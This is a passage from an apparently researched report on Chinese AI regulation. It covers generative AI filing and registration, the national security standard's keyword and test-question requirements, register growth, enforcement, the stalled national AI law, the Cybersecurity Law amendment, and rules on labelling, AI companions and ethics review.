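The rules contain no exemption for testing, so companies cannot avoid the filing procedure by releasing a service as a trial open to anyone. Some companies assume that a public beta test does not count as a service to the public, which Cui and colleagues list as a common mistake.

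### Registration

Registration covers apps and features that call a filed model directly, through a programming interface or by other means. The operator submits a form, evidence of which model it uses, its user agreement and privacy policy, its internal security rules, a keyword list, test questions and test accounts. It does not have to submit a security assessment report, because the model's developer has already submitted one.

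Accounts differ on how closely registration applications are reviewed. Pi and colleagues describe registration as mainly record-keeping, without substantive approval beforehand. But according to Cui and colleagues, the provincial office examines the papers and tests the app, and sends it back if it fails. Their guide adds that the office reports successful applications to the national CAC before the operator receives its number, while the CAC's notices state only that local offices carry out registration. The procedure is shorter than a full filing, but a company cannot assume that its papers will be accepted without review.

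Once an app is live, its operator has to name the model it uses and show the filing or online number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. This lets users trace a chatbot in a shopping app, for example, to its underlying model.

### The security assessment and its standard

The provider writes its own security assessment report, mostly following a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which does not bind companies as a law would. However, its introduction states that it supports filing and registration, and Pi and colleagues regard it as the working benchmark for both officials and applicants. The organisations that drafted it included companies subject to assessment,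 such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups, and sets minimum numbers of blocked keywords and test questions for them:

| Group | Types of risk | Keywords for each type | Test questions for each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, obscenity, or false and harmful information | 8 | 200 | 50 |
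| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy or reputation | 7 | No minimum | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | No minimum | 20 |

In total, the company needs at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The minimums for the separate types add up to only 1,130 questions, so the company decides how to distribute at least 870 more. The questions must cover every language and output type the service offers. Some local offices ask for more than the standard. Guangdong's, for instance, asks for 200 keywords for each type of discrimination, twice the national minimum.

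The tests begin with the training data. A company should sample each source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy" content. Reviewers then check the filtered data manually and with software. The manual check covers at least 4,000 items of each kind (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96 percent must pass. The software check covers at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent must pass.

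At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The standard applies this rate to the model's output before any further processing, so a company cannot reach it just by blocking words. This is probably why reviewers ask for accounts without filters. A model can still pass if up to one in ten of its sampled answers is unacceptable, so filters are needed to catch such answers once the service is open.

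A model could also score well by refusing to answer anything difficult, so the standard adds two more question banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each type of risk in the first two groups of the table. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and revolutionary martyrs, as well as gender, age and health.

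The standard gives the pass rate for answers in its main text but puts the sample sizes and the pass rates for training data in an appendix of reference methods, so officials have some room to test differently. It is also uncertain how thoroughly they test. In its introduction, CSET questions whether the stricter requirements are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions, although they could not observe the reviews.

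### How the registers grew

The CAC publishes running totals for generative AI services. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filed services and 435 registered apps or features at the end of 2025. The figures for January and February 2026 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), which describes a routine CAC notice of 17 March. Those for March and April come from the same tracker's May entry and from Zhu and Lü. The August totals are in 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the October totals are in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

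| Date | Services filed | Added since the previous date | Apps or features registered | Added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302* | – | 105* | – |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 446 | 435 | 330 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 48 | 481 | 46 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 72 | 530 | 49 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988* | 120* | 598* | 68* |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 | 731 | 133 |
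| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 955 | 224 |

\* Calculated from the other figures.

In the first ten months of 2026, companies completed more filings and more registrations than in all of 2025. Registrations sped up more, from 49 in March and April to 224 in September and October. One likely reason is that more businesses are building on existing models instead of training their own. Another is that from April 2026 the CAC pursued apps that had skipped the procedure, so some of the later entries may be older apps that complied late.

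Subsidies may have increased the number of filings by leading some firms to file partly for the money. Chengdu's high-tech zone pays a company 500,000 yuan for completing a generative AI service filing and 50,000 yuan for filing a deep synthesis algorithm. In Shanghai's Xuhui district, a business can receive up to 5 million yuan in total for filings and registrations. Local officials evidently treat a filing number as a sign of a serious company.

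Algorithm filings form a separate and much larger register. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, the latest total available. Adding this figure to the totals for services and apps would count some products more than once. A single chatbot can appear in both the algorithm register and the list of filed services, and its operator may have filed several algorithms for it. The lists also don't show how many applications failed, because the CAC publishes only the successful ones.

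In the study by Pi and colleagues, generative AI services made up 67.3 percent of the algorithm register and technical support for generative AI another 20 percent, although the CAC had created the register for recommendation algorithms. About three-quarters of the organisations had filed only one algorithm. Tencent had filed the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek had filed two, the first of which appeared in June 2024, seven months before the model that made it famous. An outsider could have learned from the register that DeepSeek was active, but not how capable its model would be.

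The CAC has also brought new kinds of product into the existing procedure. The 124 services filed in July and August 2026 included seven that run on the user's phone. The 133 filed in September and October included three more, as well as one service for "human-like interaction", the official category that covers AI companions. The 2025 standard already had a section on models that run on a device, which must be activated through official channels, check their output against a keyword list even offline, keep safety logs, and receive updates when the device goes online.

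Pi and colleagues see this as a main strength of the system, since regulators can add duties to a procedure that companies and officials already know. It also gives the drafters of an AI law a reason to keep the registers, whatever they do with the separate rules. The drawback is that each addition takes the procedure further beyond what the 2022 provisions describe.

### What happens to services that do not file

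Enforcement varied in severity in the 2025 cases that Cui and colleagues collected. In Jiangsu, the provincial office found 50 websites and 42 apps that offered generative AI without filing or registering, and pressed their operators to do so by a deadline. In a Zhejiang case that the CAC publicised that September, a face-swapping app was removed from the app stores because it had launched without a security assessment.

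Shanghai's local office went further and opened penalty cases against three websites, its first under the generative AI measures. The websites had taken down their generative AI functions on the office's orders, then restored them without passing an assessment. The guide does not report a fine in any of these cases. For most companies, the practical threat is removal. Pi and colleagues found that some app stores now ask for an algorithm filing number before they list a new app. A company can therefore lose its customers without any formal penalty.

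In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI applications, and made missing filings and registrations a priority of its first phase. By July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. These products were not necessarily all unfiled, because the campaign also covered illegal content and other breaches. Officials removed more than 6 million pieces of information in the same phase.

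Zhu and Lü describe one company that inspectors caught in this period. The company had used a filed model's interface to add a question-and-answer feature to its product, and assumed that the developer's filing covered it. The local office disagreed and required the company to register too. The mistake is understandable because the 2023 measures do not mention registration, so a company that read only the rules would not learn that it exists.

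### Is the filing a licence in practice?

Pi and colleagues classify the filing system as pre-market approval, even though Chinese ministries have no power to create licences. The description fits generative AI services well, because officials issue a filing number only after the model has passed their tests.

The CAC's own texts make its position harder to defend. The filing procedure in the recommendation provisions, which also applies to generative AI, contains no provision allowing officials to refuse a complete filing because a model answered too many test questions badly. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and tests.

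The CAC's defenders can point to the same texts. Article 17 requires a security assessment as well as a filing, and officials can hardly judge an assessment without testing the product. Article 28 of the recommendation provisions also empowers them to assess algorithms, inspect providers and order corrections by a deadline. But these powers to supervise a service do not clearly include a power to delay its launch until it passes testing.

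Some Chinese scholars reject the comparison with licensing for a different reason. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that algorithm filing is a "factual" administrative act, one that records information without granting or removing a right. The article *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025) would likewise limit the authority to receiving papers and checking that the procedure is in order. This is a fair account of the rules for algorithm filing, since a provider may start its service before it files. For generative AI services it is more a proposal than a description, because the authority asks for unfiltered test accounts, which it would not need if it only received papers.

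Enforcement gives some support to the view that filing differs from licensing. The Jiangsu office gave unfiled services a deadline to file, which suggests that officials do not treat every launch without a filing number as an unlicensed business. However, the Shanghai office punished the websites that reopened without an assessment. On balance, generative AI service filing works much like a licence for a company that follows the rules, because the company has to wait for a decision with no fixed deadline. It is not known how often officials refuse a service on substantive grounds.

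### One companion app, several procedures

Suppose a small company in Guangzhou runs an app in which users talk to invented characters. The characters' replies come from another company's filed model, which the operator calls without changing it. The app also has a feed that recommends new characters and other users' posts. The operator has not trained any model, but it still has a good deal to do:

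- **Register the chat feature** with the provincial CAC office, with proof of the filed model, a keyword list, test questions and test accounts.
- **File the feed's algorithm** as personalised recommendation, within ten working days of launch.
- **File the chat algorithm** as generation and synthesis, because the deep synthesis rule applies to chat services. The model's developer files its own algorithm separately as a technical supporter.
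- **Carry out a security assessment** of the service. Registration does not call for a report, but Article 27 of the recommendation provisions requires an assessment of the feed, separately from the self-assessment in the algorithm filing.
- **Display the numbers**: the name of the model with its filing or online number, and the algorithm filing numbers with links to the published entries.

The operator also has continuing duties. It must label the chat service's output and let users switch off the personalised feed. Xie and colleagues note that it must also provide a mode for minors that limits content and time. Since July 2026 it has also had to follow the separate measures on human-like interaction.

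Small changes to the product can alter this list. If the operator dropped the feed, it would need one fewer algorithm filing and avoid the duties that go with recommendation. If it fine-tuned the model on users' conversations to give a character a steadier personality, it probably could no longer rely on the developer's filing and would need a full one of its own, with a security assessment report and months of preparation. It would also need records showing that users had authorised this use of their conversations. Under the standard, users should be able to opt out within four clicks of the app's main screen.

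## 2023–2025: the first plan for an AI law and its removal from the agenda

The State Council first planned a single AI law in 2023, while the CAC was still finishing its measures on generative AI. In 2025, the State Council dropped the law's title from its work plan and referred only to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. By then, legal scholars had published complete drafts of such a law.

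### How the plans described the law

In its 2023 legislative plan, the State Council listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to submit (预备提请) to the NPC Standing Committee, with no date or named drafter. Its annual plans list such bills separately from those it means to submit that year, which are each listed with the department responsible for drafting them. The annex to the 2023 plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, has 34 bills in preparation and 17 to be submitted that year.

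Some reports confused preparing a draft with submitting it for review. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) said the draft would go to the Standing Committee that year, while Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023), published the same evening, described only the preparation of a draft. A year later, Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), an entry in the law firm's policy tracker, made the same mistake about the next plan. Both plans called only for preparing a draft, so the government did not miss its own deadline when it submitted nothing in 2023 or 2024.

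The legislature was more cautious from the start. Its Standing Committee released its own 2023 plan on 29 May, a few days before the State Council's became public. According to NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023), the preparatory list included new laws on telecommunications and cybercrime, but none on AI.

In September the Standing Committee published a plan for its whole term, which ends in 2028. NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature, translated it in full. None of the plan's 130 numbered projects is an AI law. AI appears in a catch-all clause after the highest-priority group. Under this clause, the Standing Committee will schedule legislation to advance "scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of artificial intelligence" at a suitable time if the Party leadership's decisions call for it. The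 clause would let an AI bill move ahead of listed projects. But it covers amendments, repeals, interpretations and decisions as well as new laws, so the committee could satisfy it without passing an AI law.

In 2023 a group of NPC delegates led by Fang Lan proposed an AI law to protect human rights, regulate AI ethics and set up a supervisory framework. According to the legislative newsletter *January 2024* (Changhao, 2024), the NPC's education and science committee answered that State Council agencies were doing preliminary research, in particular on privacy and liability for harm. The committee promised to press the agencies to draft faster, so that the law could enter an annual legislative plan "when the conditions are ripe".

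The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee both issued their 2024 plans in May 2024. The State Council kept the draft AI law in its plan, listing it with a revision of the Trademark Law among the bills in preparation, separate from the 21 due for submission (Wininger 2024, *China’s State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*). The NPC Standing Committee moved AI into its preparatory group, but only as a subject, not as a titled bill. It asked "the relevant parties" to continue research and drafting on several matters, including network governance and the healthy development of AI. NPC Observer (2024) explains that bills in this group will most likely pass eventually but are a lower priority. It counts 23 titled projects in the group and treats AI as an addition to them.

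The State Council removed the AI law from its annual legislative plan in *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), issued on 4 May. The law is among neither the 16 bills for submission nor the 25 in preparation. The only remaining reference to AI legislation is a sentence at the end of the paragraph on science, education and culture: "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence".

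| Plan | Entry on AI | Category |
|---|---|---|
| NPC Standing Committee, 2023 | No AI law among the new laws | None |
| State Council, 2023 | "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" (人工智能法草案) | Preparatory, no drafter named |
| NPC Standing Committee, 2023–2028 | "Healthy development" of AI (人工智能健康发展) | Catch-all clause, outside the numbered projects |
| NPC Standing Committee, 2024 | Legislative projects on network governance and the "healthy development" of AI, among other subjects | Preparatory, no title |
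| State Council, 2024 | "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" | Preparatory |
| NPC Standing Committee, 2025 | Legislative projects on unlawful online conduct and the "healthy development" of AI, among other subjects | Preparatory, no title |
| State Council, 2025 | "Advance legislative work" on the "healthy development" of AI (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作) | Outside both lists of bills |

In 2025 the State Council adopted the phrase "healthy development", which the legislature's Standing Committee had used nearly two years earlier. The Standing Committee had never promised an AI law by name. Neither body explained the State Council's change in wording.

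Bills often stay on the preparatory list for years, so the AI law could have remained there without embarrassing anyone. Its removal was unusual compared with what happened to the other 33 drafts on the 2023 list. Allowing for changes of title, ten of them had moved up to the submission list by 2025, 13 were still in preparation, and eight had left because they had reached the Standing Committee or had a place on its review schedule. Only the pharmacists law and an amendment on animal and plant quarantine had, like the AI law, disappeared from the State Council's lists without moving on to the legislature's. The published 2025 plan is marked as abridged, so there is a small chance that the full version includes more about AI.

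A topic listed in a legislative plan without a bill title can still become a bill quickly. The sentence on AI in the Standing Committee's 2024 plan also called for research on a "comprehensive law" on finance. The committee's 2025 plan listed a Finance Law for first review, and the State Council's plan named four financial agencies to draft it. The trademark revision, which had been listed with the AI law in 2024, moved up to the submission list in 2025. Limited drafting capacity alone therefore does not explain why the AI law made no such progress.

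The legislature promised only more study of AI legislation. China Daily reported in March 2025 that the Standing Committee, in its work report to the full NPC, said it would intensify research on legislation for AI, the digital economy and big data. In June the committee announced a motion for an AI law that would include state funding and favourable financial policies for innovation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025). The motion was probably another proposal from delegates. Changhao notes that the NPC has not acted directly on such a proposal in decades and instead refers them to its committees.

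### The Academy's model law

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research institution, published *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* in August 2023, about two months after the State Council's plan and before any official draft. The model law has no official status. The legal scholar Zhou Hui led the group, which had been studying AI ethics review for an Academy project. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, arranged the English translation.

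The model law covers, in order, general principles, support for the industry, supervision, the duties of developers and providers, and legal liability. It would create a National AI Office (国家人工智能办公室) as the main regulator. China has no such body; the CAC leads on public-facing services, while the ministries for industry, science, public security and other fields each supervise part of the rest.

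The new office would draw up a negative list (负面清单) of AI products and services that could do serious harm. China already uses a negative list for foreign investment, which it restricts only in the listed sectors. Under the model law, a company would need a permit before developing or offering anything on the AI list. For everything else, it would only have to make a filing.

If the office put systems that control a power grid on the negative list, a laboratory would need a permit to build one, even if it never offered the system to anyone. A retailer with a shopping chatbot would only have to file. The CAC's rules, by contrast, exempt the laboratory but not the retailer, because they regulate services for their influence on the public rather than for the damage a system could cause, which is the basis of the negative list.

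A permit of this kind needs a law, because ministries cannot create licences. The law could also settle the dispute over the CAC's testing before launch by stating which systems need approval, who decides and on what grounds. How much companies gain would depend on the list of these systems, which the model law leaves the regulator to write. A short list would free most developers from advance testing, while a long one could require a licence for work that now needs no approval.

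The group published version 1.1 of the text later in 2023, version 2.0 jointly with several law schools and institutes on 16 April 2024, and version 3.0 in 2025. According to Akin Gump's entry, the main change in version 2.0 was a clearer separation between licensing for AI on the negative list and registration for other AI, intended to spare companies burdens that would disrupt their business plans. The 2024 changes suggest that the drafters had heard the objection that permits would slow the industry, and chose to narrow the permit system instead of dropping it.

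Such a law would not have immediately ended the CAC's three rules, and much of their detail, such as consent for edited faces or the off switch for recommendations, could have continued under it. The filing system would have been harder to keep unchanged, because companies file with the CAC under the present rules but would answer to the National AI Office under the model law. Unless the two systems were merged, a chatbot's operator could have had to give the same information to both regulators. The CAC would also have lost or had to share its power to decide which models reach the public.

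### The 2024 scholars' proposal

A second group of experts published its own draft law on 16 March 2024, a month before version 2.0 of the model law. According to Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), seven law schools drafted it with support from other universities and offered it to the public and the legislature. Its best-known author is Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law.

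This proposal gives more space to particular uses and to the people affected by them. It has separate chapters on industry promotion, users' rights, the duties of developers and providers, and special applications such as AI in government bodies and medicine. A national AI authority would coordinate supervision, and other departments would supervise AI in their own fields.

The drafters addressed risk through a category called "critical AI" (关键人工智能), which includes AI in critical infrastructure and foundation models (large models on which others build) above a certain scale. Developers and providers of critical AI would have heavier safety duties than others. A hospital's diagnostic system could therefore face duties both as a medical application and, if it met the test, as critical AI. The model law's division is easier to apply because it depends only on whether a product is on the list.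 But the critical AI category is closer to Chinese data and cybersecurity law, which already imposes extra duties for "important data" and "critical information infrastructure".

The proposal also deals with copyright, which ministry rules cannot settle. It would let developers train models on protected works without permission under certain conditions.

The proposal's effect on those rules would have depended largely on how the new authority divided its work with the CAC. The proposal leaves room for detailed rules on particular technologies, which could have included those on labelling or face-swapping. Officials would also have had to decide whether to base filing on influence over public opinion, on whether a system was critical AI, or on both, because a service with great influence on public opinion may not be critical AI, while an industrial control system can be critical without any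 public users.

Neither group treated a single statute as the only possible form. Hu Ming and Hong Tao of Zhejiang University went further in *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开* (2024) and proposed a family of laws, with a basic AI law as the main body and an industry promotion law and a technical standards law as branches. They distinguished a unified model, with one law from top to bottom, from a dispersed model made up of many separate enactments. They argued that the inclusion of an AI law in the 2023 plan had settled whether to legislate, and that the remaining question was how. The State Council undermined that premise when it removed the named draft in 2025.

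### Why the law stalled

The fullest official explanation of the delay is a speech that Wang Hongyu gave in Beijing on 11 July 2024. Wang directed the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the staff body that does legal work for the NPC Standing Committee. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarised the speech and noted that an official in that position needs the commission's approval to speak at such an event.

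Wang feared that the law might hold back the industry. Wang argued that there was no need to exaggerate the risks of AI at an early stage, that pursuing safety too far could leave China stagnant and uncompetitive, and that "not developing" was itself the greatest insecurity. Wang cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person to walk ahead of a motor vehicle and which many people blame for the slow start of British carmaking. Competition between major powers came up repeatedly, along with comparisons of the American and European approaches.

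The speech also set out an order of preference:

1. Use legal or judicial interpretation to apply existing law to new problems, for instance to the fair use of works in training large models.
2. Let local governments or the State Council legislate for particular uses, as China has done with connected vehicles.
3. Deal with urgent problems through "small, fast, and nimble" (小快灵) legislation, or by amending existing laws.

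Wang did not reject an AI law. Wang said a general law should focus on common and fundamental questions and fit with the laws on personal information, cybersecurity and data, because different uses need different rules on risk and liability. This outline is closer to a law placed above specialised rules than to one replacing them, but it came from one official, two years before the State Council's 2026 commitment.

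The speech is good evidence of how the legislature's staff saw the matter. It explains the 2025 deletion less directly, because Wang spoke ten months earlier, when the State Council's plan still named the draft. Later events do fit the order of preference. The Standing Committee scheduled an amendment of the Cybersecurity Law for 2025, and that amendment later included an article on AI. The State Council's 2025 plan also encouraged "small, fast, and nimble" lawmaking, but only by local governments. Geopolitechs concluded from the speech that no AI law would pass for at least two or three years, and more than two years later, none has.

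The evidence that fast technical change caused the delay is more circumstantial. The NPC's education and science committee said conditions were not yet ripe. In its entry on the scholars' proposal, Akin Gump attributed the uncertain timetable to the complexity of the legal issues and cited an official who had described continuing research into AI ethics, morality and safety. These accounts refer to unsettled legal questions, so attributing the delay to technical change is an inference, though a reasonable one. Legislators can hardly decide who should be liable for a model's errors while companies are still changing how they build and supply models, and an outdated law is harder to amend than a ministry rule.

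Rivalry between ministries is the most familiar explanation for slow lawmaking in China, but in this case it has the least direct evidence of any explanation and is inferred from incentives. Seven bodies with different missions signed the generative AI measures. The CAC controls content, while the state planning commission and the industry ministry want growth. Both expert drafts would have given a national AI authority powers that some of these bodies already held, so officials who expected to lose influence had a reason to object.

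The plans offer little evidence that a dispute over who would draft the AI law held it up. The 2023 annex lists no drafter for any of its 34 preparatory bills, including the AI law. In the 2025 plan, the State Council told the Ministry of Justice to coordinate serious disagreements and prevent long delays, but this instruction applied to all bills. Overlapping responsibilities among agencies may have slowed the AI law, but they do not by themselves keep a bill off the agenda, since the central bank and three other agencies drafted the Finance Law together.

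Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, offers a broader theory in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments on China's latest five-year plan. She describes "trigger-based regulation", a term from the plan, in which regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. The state therefore often puts off sweeping legislation until problems are "highly visible, systematic, and politically salient". She argues that this tolerance helped China's internet companies grow early on, and that officials have taken a similar stance towards generative AI.

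The first two AI rules support her theory, since officials were reacting to the outcry over delivery riders and the spread of face-swapping. The generative AI measures fit it less well. When the CAC drafted them, Chinese companies had barely begun to offer chatbots to the public, so the agency was reacting mainly to a foreign product and to harms it expected. Her theory also cannot explain on its own why the State Council named an AI law in 2023 and removed the name in 2025, because waiting for visible harm would have been a reason to leave the law out from the beginning.

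Zhang herself points out that if the state waits and then regulates suddenly, it can frighten investors and entrepreneurs, as the earlier crackdown on technology companies did. She also says that waiting would block some technologies. Driverless cars, for example, cannot use public roads until the rules change, so the state has to act first, with pilot zones and new provisions on liability and insurance.

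Supporters of an AI law in these years disagreed with the policy of waiting, though they were not responding to her. Fang Lan and the other delegates argued in 2023 that safety, ethics and privacy problems were already pressing. The Academy's group built its model law around permits granted before development, which make sense only if some harms are too serious to wait for. Officials can learn from complaints about a faulty recommendation feed and correct the rule, but that approach works much less well for a system whose first serious failure could be very large.

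## 2025–2026: new separate rules and an AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

In 2024 Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission recommended interpreting existing law, amending it and issuing narrow rules before trying to write a general AI law. Chinese authorities took all these steps in 2025 and 2026 and left the three earlier AI rules in force.

| Instrument | In force | Lead body | Rank | Link to filing |
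|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | CAC, with three other departments | Normative document | Providers submit labelling materials when they file |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | NPC Standing Committee | Law | None |
| Ethics review measures (trial) | March 2026 | Industry ministry, with other departments | Probably a normative document | A completed filing can replace an expert review |
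| Interim measures on human-like interactive services | July 2026 | CAC | Probably a ministry rule | Separate security assessment report to the provincial CAC office |
| Opinions on AI disputes | September 2026 | Supreme People's Court | Judicial policy document | None |

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016, and work on amending it began before ChatGPT became a concern. The legislative history in NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* starts with a public consultation in September 2022. The NPC Standing Committee first reviewed the amendment in September 2025 and passed it at a second review on 28 October. The AI article was a late addition. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, some committee members, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to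 respond to the rapid spread of AI. Legislators could add AI to a national law within weeks because they were already amending this one.

In CSET's English text, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the short new Article 20 commits the state to supporting basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, and to building up training data resources and computing power. The state also commits to improving ethical norms, strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision", and promoting the "healthy development" of AI. A second paragraph supports using AI to protect networks.

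Article 20 places no duty on companies. Every clause has the state as its subject, and the penalties in Articles 61 to 75 do not mention Article 20. Nor does Article 20 define AI, name a regulator or refer to filing. By contrast, Article 25 of the same law allows companies to sell key network equipment and specialised security products only after certification or testing, and Article 63 sets fines for selling them without either. Legislators did not extend this system to AI models.

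Article 20 gives ministry rules a slightly firmer legal basis. When the CAC adds duties by rule, it can now cite a law that calls for risk assessment and security supervision of AI, and the ethics review measures can rely on the article's wording on ethical norms. But Article 20 does not tell any department to make rules, unlike Article 62 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which has the CAC coordinate special rules on personal information in AI and other new technologies. It also does not create a licence, so the objection that the CAC tests generative AI services before launch without a clear legal basis still stands.

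Zhi Zhenfeng is more positive, telling Legal Daily that the clause provides a "solid legal basis" for the healthy development of AI. But Zhi has also proposed raising the legal level of filing and security assessment, which would hardly be necessary if Article 20 already supported them well.

The higher fines in the amendment probably matter more to companies. Before 2026, an ordinary network operator that neglected its security duties faced a fine of at most 100,000 yuan. The maximum is now 2 million yuan if the consequences are grave, such as a large-scale data leak, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Under Article 69, an operator that refuses an official order to stop transmitting banned information can be fined up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases, and officials can close its app. The generative AI measures refer violations to their parent laws first, so these increases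 apply to AI providers without any change to the measures.

The increases do not apply to every violation, though. Article 69 covers only information that a law or administrative regulation prohibits, so it does not cover content banned only by a ministry rule. The Cybersecurity Law also does not punish failure to file an algorithm.

Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) presented the amendment as part of a turn towards "a more sector-specific regulatory approach". This reading was reasonable in October 2025, five months after the State Council had dropped the AI law from its plan. But the AI clause is so general that it could equally be a placeholder until a fuller law is ready.

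### Labels that stay with the content

The CAC, the industry and public security ministries, and the broadcasting regulator issued the labelling measures in March 2025, to take effect that September. The deep synthesis rule already required providers to label output, but it did not specify where a label should go or what should happen once a user posted the file elsewhere.

The measures require two kinds of label. A visible label uses text, sound or graphics to show people that AI made the content. An embedded label is stored in the file's metadata, which viewers do not normally see. According to Xie and colleagues, it must include the provider's name or code and a content number. If someone downloads a generated video and uploads it to another site, that site can read the metadata and tell viewers that AI made the video.

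The labelling rules also cover companies that don't generate content themselves. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for embedded labels. If they find other signs of AI generation, they must warn viewers that the content may be synthetic. App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling materials. Providers must also supply these materials when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. The CAC has thus again used filing to check compliance with a new duty.

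The labelling measures set no penalties of their own and refer violations to existing laws, regulations and ministry rules. A mandatory national standard with the technical details took effect on the same day, and Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network products and services to comply with such standards. But the fines for breaching Article 24 cover only three acts: installing malicious programs, failing to deal with security defects, and ending security maintenance early. A missing AI label is none of these, so officials have to find a penalty in another provision.

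### AI companions

The CAC published a draft of the interim measures on human-like interactive services in December 2025. The final text is probably a ministry rule, since it follows the form of the generative AI measures. It covers services that imitate a person's character and ways of thinking and speaking to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Virtual partners and AI counselling are typical examples. It does not cover customer service bots, question-answering tools or work assistants.

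The three earlier rules mostly cover what a system shows or produces, while the new measures also cover how a long relationship with a chatbot may affect its user. According to Xie and colleagues, a provider may not aim to replace users' social contact, control them psychologically or make them dependent. It must remind users that they are talking to AI, verify their age when they register or activate the function, and never offer minors a virtual intimate relationship. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with comfort and encourage the user to seek help. If a user threatens suicide or self-harm, or has suffered or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

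For this one kind of service, the measures restore some of the protection against overreliance that the CAC dropped for adults when it finalised the generative AI measures.

The security assessment also has new triggers. A provider must submit a report to the provincial CAC office when it launches a human-like service or adds human-like functions to an existing one, when new technology changes the service substantially, or when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must also report if the service may threaten national security or the public interest. The small Guangzhou company with the companion app needed no assessment report to register, but it now has to write one because of what its app does to users, regardless of who trained the model.

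The boundary between companion apps and general assistants will be hard to draw. People confide in general assistants too, and one that remembers months of conversations may offer much the same emotional interaction as a companion app. A provider can reduce the risk by making its assistant less personal, but the exclusion for work assistants does not make clear how officials should treat one that users have come to see as a friend.

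In April 2026 officials published the next rules in this series, draft measures on digital virtual humans such as AI presenters and virtual idols. Providers would have to display a "digital human" label throughout the service, and cancel a virtual human if the real person it depicts withdraws consent. A companion app with an animated face could then fall under both sets of measures, as well as the labelling measures and the three earlier rules.

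### Ethics review and guidance on agents

The ethics review measures cover work that the generative AI measures exempt. They apply to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that carry out AI research and development in mainland China, whether or not the public uses the result. They are probably a normative document, like the 2023 general rules on science ethics review, which they adapt to AI.

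An institution must set up an ethics committee with members from technical, applied, ethical and legal backgrounds, and register it on a national platform. The committee reviews projects first and reports every year. Outside experts must then review three kinds of high-risk work again:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's emotions or health;
- algorithms that can guide public attitudes;
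- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety is at stake.

A laboratory that trains a powerful model for its own use must therefore get an ethics review, although it does not have to file. This only partly closes the gap that the research exemption left, because the first reviewers work for the institution whose project they judge, and high capability alone does not make expert review mandatory.

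The second category is close to the CAC's test of public opinion or social mobilisation capacity, so the same model could go through two similar reviews. Xie and colleagues explain that the measures let a developer skip the second expert review if it has already filed or registered under the earlier rules and that procedure included an ethics review. Filing under the 2022 provisions may not meet this condition, because they require a provider to have internal ethics rules but do not require experts to review each algorithm.

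Guidance on AI agents followed in May 2026. An agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or editing files, with little supervision. Raymond Sun (2026), in the AI regulation newsletter *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, calls the guidance "implementation guidelines". Such guidance cannot by itself create a licence requirement or a fine. If an agent generates content for the public, its provider still has binding duties under the earlier rules.

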